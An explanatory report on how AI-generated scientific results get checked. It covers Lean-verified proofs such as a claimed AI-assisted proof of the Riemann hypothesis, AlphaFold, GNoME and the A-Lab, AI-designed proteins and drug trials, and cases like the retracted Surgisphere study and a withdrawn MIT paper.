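Lean can check a proof, but a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof even though the intended theorem hasn't been proved.

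Matching a formal statement to the original mathematics can take a lot of work. The Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code just to state, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. By far the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false.

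Compiling is easier in principle, but it can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory compiling them. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A program called comparator helps with the third question by checking that the code proves the intended theorem and that nobody has changed a definition to make the theorem trivial. For the fourth, a user can run the proof through several independent checkers. Both checks take computing time but very little expert time, so in the inequality *N* × *h* ≤ *H*, *h* has fallen to roughly the time it takes to read the statement.

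### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

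Alpöge says that he set the direction and that Claude came up with a crucial chain of steps known as theta lifts, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). The work took months of repeated attempts. In August Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but accidentally found a smaller result about the zeta function.

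Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, without a paper. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems about a related family of functions. He said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had deliberately let the proof grow absurdly long. The real length was about 60,000 pages, Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

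The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and some people questioned the company's motives. A computer-checked proof makes motives irrelevant to whether a theorem is true. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to each of Buzzard's first three questions and found no sign of an exploited bug.

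Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, so the statement was the easy part this time. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, more than a year before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks, which he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In one of them, the proof checker nanoda went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors.

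Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). Terence Tao said that, on a first look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results he posted about that day.

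Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which limits the size of a sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but has to trust Lean for the hardest part.

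On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the proof was wrong because the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof Alpöge announced was right, although people could not read it as they could Masullo's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Masullo had planned to spend another year on his draft.

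### OpenAI's October papers

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) counts 377 results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, though others count 372. Most came from a single prompt. Nobody seems to have published how many of these results people have since read through, explained or used.

As of 12 November, nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's four questions to many of the papers. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures, but of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but it posted the code alongside the papers, and a hurried reader could easily take that as confirmation of the main theorems.

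McBurnett ran consistency checks on all the formal proofs that OpenAI supplied, and says he did not understand any of them. One person with software can therefore do part of the checking for hundreds of theorems, but running these checks would not enable anyone to explain them.

The papers also made it hard to see which ideas were new. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI did not bother. Besides giving credit, a proper citation tells readers where to find an earlier and perhaps clearer version of an argument. Lean cannot detect missing citations, because a theorem is just as valid without them.

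### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's answer was a flow that breaks down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The company published a 166-page written proof and a Lean version.

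*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page written proof. This does not mean that the theorem is false. If Buzzard's four questions have satisfactory answers for the Lean proof, its formal statement is true. But no program has checked the written argument, which people would read to learn why the theorem is true.

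Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. The task is even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in general. Such results only rule out guarantees that cover every case. A careful person can still compare one paper with its translation, just as a programmer can often tell that a particular program will stop.

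The problem did not arise with the Riemann proof, which had no written version to contradict. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster later removed the outside force from the Navier–Stokes result, again with a lot of help from AI. Tao considers the strategy of their paper broadly clear, though the proof still needs a proper write-up.

### Tao's five stages

Tao had predicted much of this in August. A theorem passes through five stages on its way into settled knowledge, according to Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Applied to the Riemann hypothesis, they look like this:

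| Stage | What has to happen | The Riemann hypothesis at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Done |
| Verification | Someone confirms that it is correct | Done within a day |
| Exposition | Someone writes it up clearly | Drafts that still take some steps on trust |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work | Barely begun |
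| Canonicalisation | The best version enters the textbooks | Not begun |

Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and readable papers faster than volunteers can referee them. He expects even the published results to be too numerous to work into a settled theory.

Faster checking reduces the backlog of unchecked proofs but can increase the backlog of checked proofs waiting to be written up. Suppose mathematicians and AI systems find 100 proofs a month, and people can check 20 of them and write up 15. The write-up backlog then grows by 5 a month. If Lean makes it possible to check all 100, the backlog grows by 85 a month, and there are still only 15 new readable proofs.

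A website devoted to the problems of Paul Erdős hosts dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for. Cosme Llópez reports that the share of arXiv mathematics papers disclosing a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August. Some of this increase could be because authors have become more willing to disclose AI use.

Easy verification may also weaken the incentive to explain proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up. An author used to have to explain a proof to get credit for it. If the Lean code is enough, a busy author can put off the explanation and may never write it.

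Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and improving old proofs. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. On this view, the Riemann proof is still incomplete, even though it is certainly correct.

The Navier–Stokes problem is valuable mostly for the new methods people develop while trying to solve it. It has little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Few people will spend ten years on a problem that has already been solved, and an unreadable proof gives mathematicians little to build on.

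### Whether AI can write the explanations too

AI might also do the explaining, and progress on the Riemann proof was fast. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A longer edition for readers had about 300,000 lines. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the compact edition. He also published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof linked to the code. Within ten days Axiom extended the method to a wider class of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody had formalised.

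This is strong evidence that AI can speed up digestion. The reduction in length is less impressive than it sounds, because Alpöge had let the original grow far longer than necessary. The proof was also the most famous in the world, and nobody is likely to write three guides to an average result from OpenAI's October release.

According to McBurnett, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents that distil a huge library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can learn from. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July but says the views predate that work. Jeremy Avigad, who has worked on formal proof for many years, is also hopeful. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he finds mathematicians' reactions to AI generally positive, even though they expect their daily work to change.

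Tao finds the current record mixed. AI-written proofs often spend pages on trivial steps and cover the interesting ones only briefly. Their prose can also be too smooth, which could make a proof easy to read but hard to learn from. When a human author found a step difficult, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so the reader knows where to slow down. As a student, Tao learned Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through his difficult papers.

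In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how AI proofs differ from human ones. They had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book, and compared the earlier results that each proof cited. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The AI models tended to build each argument from these basics instead of using the theorems that Euclid had just proved.

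If AI proofs in modern mathematics have the same habit, they will be harder to follow, because experts think in terms of big, familiar theorems. But the human proofs in the comparison all come from Euclid, who often left basic assumptions unstated, while the models had to list everything they used. About 68% of the proofs by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same line of argument as Euclid's at a different level of detail. The difference in style may therefore be smaller than it appears from the citation counts.

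Mathematicians could test whether a readable guide has helped anyone understand the theorem by asking a number theorist who has studied the guide to adapt the method to a new problem, or to spot a deliberate mistake in it, without asking the AI. Success would be better evidence of understanding than the existence of the guide.

### The four-colour theorem and proofs nobody can read

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about AI. Li and colleagues report that the letter called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Some mathematicians go further and see little use in a proof that nobody can follow.

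Mathematicians have argued about computer-aided proofs before, over Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a version that left 633 cases for a computer to check, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. These proofs removed most doubts about whether the theorem was true, and mathematicians accepted it even though they still had no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

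The precedent suggests that mathematicians will accept the Riemann proof too, and in one respect they already have. It also suggests that shortening and checking a proof may never lead to a satisfying explanation. But Appel and Haken could explain their strategy, so people failed to grasp only the routine part of their proof, whereas many of the ideas in the Riemann proof are not understood. That is a greater loss, but also a reason to expect more progress, because a proof that seems to draw on much of modern number theory probably has more to discover in it than a list of map colourings.

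A proof can be useful even if nobody has read it. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now remove that condition without understanding any of Alpöge's code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes the related point that once someone has formalised a lemma for Lean's library, anyone can build on it indefinitely, so formal mathematics gets easier as the library grows.

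Tao's view that the last stages matter most has some historical support. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It took 500 pages, and other mathematicians mostly ignored it. They paid attention when Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824. Ruffini had no program to check his proof, however. If a similar proof came with a Lean certificate today, mathematicians might believe it within a day and still wait 25 years for someone to explain the result.

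The Clay Institute's rules leave time to check a proof. 虎嗅网 reports that the proof must be formally published, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance before its author can collect the million-dollar prize.

### Why other sciences can't copy this

Lean works because mathematicians choose their own starting points. Once they have agreed on the axioms and definitions, nothing outside the proof can make the theorem false. A chemist's claim that a catalyst works at 200 degrees can't be settled from axioms, because it is about what happens in a flask.

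In mathematics, Buzzard's first question is usually the only one that needs an expert, but in an empirical science it covers almost everything that needs checking. A biologist could use Lean to confirm that a formula for estimating a drug's effect is correct, but not that the nurses recorded the right doses or that the patients took their pills. Physics has the same limit, even where its theories are fully mathematical. A proof could establish that a theory of particles is consistent, but only experiments can show that it describes real particles.

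Other sciences can still use formal proof for parts of their work, such as derivations, statistical formulas and software that controls instruments. This would catch some errors that referees miss, but it would not speed up the slowest checks, such as experiments that have to wait for cells to divide.

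## AI predictions that need a laboratory or a clinical trial

An AI system can predict a protein's shape or propose a drug in minutes, but someone still has to make the protein or drug and see what it does. A chemist might do this in a day, but making and testing a new medicine can take ten years. Scientists can sometimes make good use of AI predictions even when testing is slow, as biologists found with AlphaFold.

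### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Biologists already had a good way to test predictions of protein shapes when the AI system AlphaFold appeared. Since 1994 they have held a competition called CASP every two years, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions without seeing the answers, and independent assessors score the predictions. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment.

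AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means the amino acid's predicted position is probably very accurate. A score below 50 means the position is unreliable, and that stretch of the protein may have no fixed shape. The scores help users decide which predictions to check first. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predictions in a free database, which covered more than 200 million proteins by 2022. Many early users had spent years working out protein shapes themselves, and they used the predictions to interpret their own X-ray data, so AlphaFold sped up experiments as well as making some unnecessary.

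Few problems suit AI as well as predicting protein structures. Shaywitz points out in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AlphaFold could learn from decades of experimental work, and that proteins fold in similar ways across very distant species, so data on one species help with predictions for another. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science* (2026), regard AlphaFold as a strong aid to design, but warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back scientific output for a long time.

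AlphaFold's confidence scores can mislead because they describe each part of the chain separately. Two parts can both score 95 while AlphaFold puts them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of this error, but a hurried user may not check it. Proteins can also change shape when a drug attaches to them. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data and found that many fitted closely, but some parts with very high confidence scores did not. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. The errors matter more to a drug chemist, who may need the exact positions of a few atoms, than to a biologist who wants the general shape.

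### The new crystals of 2023

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of 2.2 million crystals predicted by its system GNoME. DeepMind considered about 380,000 of them stable, which roughly means that the same elements could not reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. Other scientists had already made 736 of these independently. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the share already made, about 0.2%, is not a success rate.

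The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A calculation can show that a crystal would be stable without showing how to make it or what it would be good for.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, seemed to have solved the first of these problems. It mixed and heated powders, took X-ray patterns of the products and used AI to identify them. Its targets were 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days the lab worked through all 58 and made more than 40 new compounds.

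Other chemists soon challenged the identifications. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, critics including Robert Palgrave of University College London found "systematic errors all the way through". Leeman, Liu and colleagues followed with a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that about two-thirds of its successes were probably already known compounds.

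The main difficulty was disorder. A calculation might predict a crystal in which two similar metals alternate regularly. In a furnace, the metals may instead mix at random, forming a familiar alloy with a very similar X-ray pattern. Software set up to look for the regular crystal can easily misidentify the alloy as that crystal.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with more data. Chemistry World reports that he had "no doubt" a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues later re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and published a correction in *Nature* about two years after the original paper. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data and explained that "new" had meant new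 to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

The A-Lab robot had therefore done better at making its target compounds than the harshest criticism implied, but the claim that it had discovered more than 40 new materials did not hold up. The A-Lab produced its results in 17 days, but correcting the record took about two years. It tested only whether it could make the compounds, so finding out whether one of them makes a better battery would take many more experiments.

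### How many tests it takes to find a protein that binds

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a common first step is to find a molecule that binds to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design such molecules by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

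At that rate, a laboratory needs about nine tests for each success on average. A run of bad luck could take longer. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the chance of at least one success in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − 0.109)*ⁿ*,

which reaches 95% at 26 tests.

The average combines very different results for the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successful designs. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the easiest target needed fewer than four tests per success and the hardest needed 64. The figure of 64 is very uncertain because it depends on a single success.

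RFdiffusion, a specialised design system, had an overall success rate of 19% in its original 2023 paper, based on tests of 95 designs for each of five targets. Comparing this rate with another system's doesn't prove which is better, because research groups can screen their designs differently before testing them and define binding differently. A laboratory that tests only the best ten of 1,000 designs will usually report a higher success rate than one that tests the best 300.

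Starting from a protein that already works is much easier. In OpenAI's second experiment, the model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound.

OpenAI also reported that an internal model scored 43.7% on MotifBench, a computer-only test of protein design, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. In earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI had cautioned that such tests are often of limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. The 35 proteins that bound in the laboratory are stronger evidence, though a small protein that binds is still far from being a medicine.

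### From a molecule that binds to a medicine

A drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe and help the patient. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but that companies sell only thousands of drugs. OpenAI's proteins still need to be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

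If a molecule passes enough laboratory and animal tests, a company can ask to try it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each phase of testing.

| Phase | Main purpose | People | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
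| 3 | Comparison with the alternative | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

On these figures, of 100 drugs that start Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven reach FDA review. About 16 drugs must therefore enter trials for one to reach review.

Suppose, very generously, that each of the 16 drugs needed only one molecule that binds. At nine tests each, a laboratory would run about 150 binding tests. If AI made every protein design bind, the laboratory would need only 16 tests, but the company would still have to run 16 Phase 1 trials, 11 Phase 2 trials and three or four Phase 3 trials. Running fewer binding tests would save money, but only a small amount compared with the cost of the trials.

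*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is typical, though the sample was small. This pattern suggests that AI had become good at designing drug-like molecules but not at choosing ones that would help patients.

Better Phase 1 results alone don't change much. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 85% would increase the number of drugs that reach the FDA from about six per 100 to about eight. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 33% to 50% instead would increase it to almost ten. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Shaywitz co-wrote, concludes that improving trial success, especially around Phase 2, would help most.

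Most AI-discovered drugs have not completed clinical testing. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. Many of the other 109 were still being tested. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

Which drug counts as the first AI-discovered drug to be approved may depend on how "AI-discovered" is defined. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In its Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved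 drug".

Rentosertib is a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks, which its maker, Insilico Medicine, says took less than 18 months. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The first Phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, so this trial should take about twice as long as the discovery did.

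Several other drugs have failed or stalled. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers abandoned it two years after the trials began. Verge Genomics' AI-discovered drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, missed its main goal in an early trial, in which a marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company founded to use AlphaFold to develop medicines, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not put a drug into human trials by July.

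Regulators have mostly changed the steps around clinical trials. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how companies should justify AI models that support claims about a drug's safety or effectiveness. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so an AI-designed molecule faces the same trials as any other. In April 2025 the agency announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for some drugs, including antibodies. It also gave zasocitinib a priority review, with a target of about six months for a decision instead of ten. These changes could save months, but none shortens the year of treatment in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist interviewed by Fortune (2025), says drug development is deliberately slow to ensure that drugs are safe and work.

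### What made some predictions easier to use

The four cases differ in how much a test costs, how well users can judge a prediction before testing it, what the users know, and who suffers if the prediction is wrong.

| | Cost of a test | Stated confidence | Expertise of users | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein shapes | Often months of laboratory work | A score for each amino acid, with blind tests of accuracy | Often high | Usually a wasted experiment |
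| The A-Lab's compounds | A furnace run and an X-ray pattern | The software's own reading of the pattern | High among the chemists who read the paper | Wasted work and a misleading record |
| OpenAI's protein designs | A small laboratory test | A ranking by specialised models | High | Usually a failed test |
| New medicines | Hundreds of patients for months or years | A weak guide to whether patients will benefit | Doctors can judge trials, but patients usually can't | Injury or death |

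The A-Lab's tests were cheap, but its software misinterpreted some of the results. AlphaFold's predictions were much more expensive to check, yet biologists used them well because they knew roughly how far to trust each one and could often combine them with their own data. In these two cases, the reliability of the stated confidence and the expertise of the users mattered more than the cost of a test, but two cases are too few to show that this holds in general.

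Medicines fare worst on nearly every point. The harm can be serious even when the system works as intended. The software company Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients in an early trial died from the treatment. But the trial was small, and regulators had not yet approved the drug for general use. Compulsory trials create a long queue for drugs, but they make unsafe ones much less likely to reach general use.

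### Automated laboratories and simulated patients

Robots can help with the materials backlog. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, but a hundred would need about three. Better predictions can also reduce the number of tests. Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as four terms multiplied together, for asking questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, so a fourfold improvement in design can raise output fourfold even if testing gets no faster. For example, if OpenAI raised its success rate from 11% to 44%, Onava would find four times as many binding proteins with the same number of tests.

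*Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* cites the A-Lab as evidence that autonomous discovery at scale is feasible. The correction weakens this evidence, because adding more robots that misread X-ray patterns would produce more doubtful compounds. Robots also still struggle with varied work. R&D World describes AutoLabs, in which AI agents write instructions for a laboratory robot and correct their own mistakes. The physical robot fully carried out only two of its five benchmark experiments.

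Some people hope that computers will eventually simulate patients. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut the time it takes to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, expects AI to transform medicine eventually but thinks such hopes assume that we already understand human biology well enough. Shaywitz quotes her as saying "We don't." Faster simulations won't find a cure for Alzheimer's disease if they leave out its cause.

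Koller argues that AI is best at designing a molecule once someone has chosen the target it should act on. Choosing the target is often harder. In 2024, about a quarter of drug programmes, counting each drug by its target, were aimed at just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs in development. Better AI could produce more drugs for the same 37 targets without helping people whose diseases have other causes.

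More data on human cells would help only if the data predict what happens in patients. The same experiment on the same kind of cell can give different results in another laboratory, and companies can often learn which data are predictive only by running trials.

A better early measurement could save a lot of time. If a blood test after three months reliably showed whether a lung drug would work, the company wouldn't have to wait a year to find out. But researchers must first follow patients long enough to prove that the test predicts their health, and regulators set a high standard for accepting such a substitute. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, who can use the same test, so Shaywitz sees a role for public funders and disease foundations.

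AI can speed up the practical side of trials sooner. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that AI will be limited to easy tasks such as statistics and paperwork, while companies still struggle to enrol patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial needs 47 centres to find about 320 patients, or roughly seven per centre.

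Recruiting patients for a trial can take longer than treating them. Generate Biomedicines gave its AI-optimised asthma antibody to the first Phase 3 patient in January 2026, but it expects to finish enrolling patients only in the first half of 2028 and to have the main results within about a year after that. If AI could find suitable patients twice as fast, the results might come about a year sooner, even without a way to simulate the human body.

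Once patients have joined a trial, its length depends on how quickly their disease changes. Doctors could see after 16 weeks whether zasocitinib had cleared a psoriasis patient's skin, but they need a year to judge rentosertib's effect on scarred lungs. If AI multiplies the number of good drug candidates, people with psoriasis will probably benefit long before people with diseases that take a decade to get worse.

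## Cases in which people relied on results nobody had examined

A drug company must run trials before it can sell a new medicine, but a health minister or trial organiser can act on a paper the day it appears. People did this long before AI could write papers, and one of the worst cases occurred in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Hospital records nobody could inspect

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19. The study covered 96,000 people, according to i-Base's *No benefit from hydroxychloroquine, with or without macrolide antibiotics*. Patients who took the drug seemed to gain nothing from it and were more likely to die. The records supposedly came from more than 600 hospitals, according to Michigan Public's *Authors Retract Hydroxychloroquine Study, Citing Concern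 Over Data* (2020). Surgisphere, a private company, had collected them, and its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was testing the same drug in Solidarity, a trial in over 400 hospitals. It decided to pause the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial a day after the paper came out, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*. The British regulator stopped a second trial, COPCOV, from enrolling patients in the UK. Authorities in several other countries also asked researchers to pause trials, according to MORU, a tropical-medicine research unit. France rolled back its recommendations for using the drug in severe cases.

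Researchers from several countries soon questioned the study's methods and data, The BMJ reported. Desai's three co-authors then arranged an independent review to check where the records came from, whether they were complete, and whether the analysis could be repeated, but Surgisphere would not hand over the dataset. On 4 June the three retracted the paper, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", according to Lincoln Daily News. By then the WHO had cleared its trial to resume.

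Peer review failed here because reviewers examined the paper but not the hospital records. Approval by a second journal gave no extra protection, because an earlier *New England Journal of Medicine* paper by three of the same authors also used Surgisphere's data.

The paused trials were also the best way to find out whether the paper was right, since they assigned the drug at random. Still, the WHO's decision was defensible. The organisers of a trial can't ignore a report in a major journal that their treatment is killing people, and the WHO only paused enrolment while a safety board looked at the evidence.

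### A study of AI that economists wanted to read

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on arXiv about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations. The Decoder and *Nature* had both covered the paper. *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* recounts that the MIT economist David Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* he was "floored", and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu praised the paper too. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, referred to it.

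On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper, and that it had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so. Acemoglu and Autor said in the same statement that they had developed concerns about the paper and reported them to MIT.

No journal had accepted the paper, so a careless referee wasn't to blame. Many readers probably took praise from two famous economists as a sign that someone had checked the results. The paper also didn't name the company, so outsiders had no one to ask.

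MIT's own procedure let the paper circulate longer. The university began a confidential review in early February but said nothing publicly until mid-May. The Congressional Research Service published its report on generative AI and work on 27 March, seven weeks into the review. Confidentiality protects students who may be innocent, but a short notice that the data were under review would have warned readers without accusing anyone.

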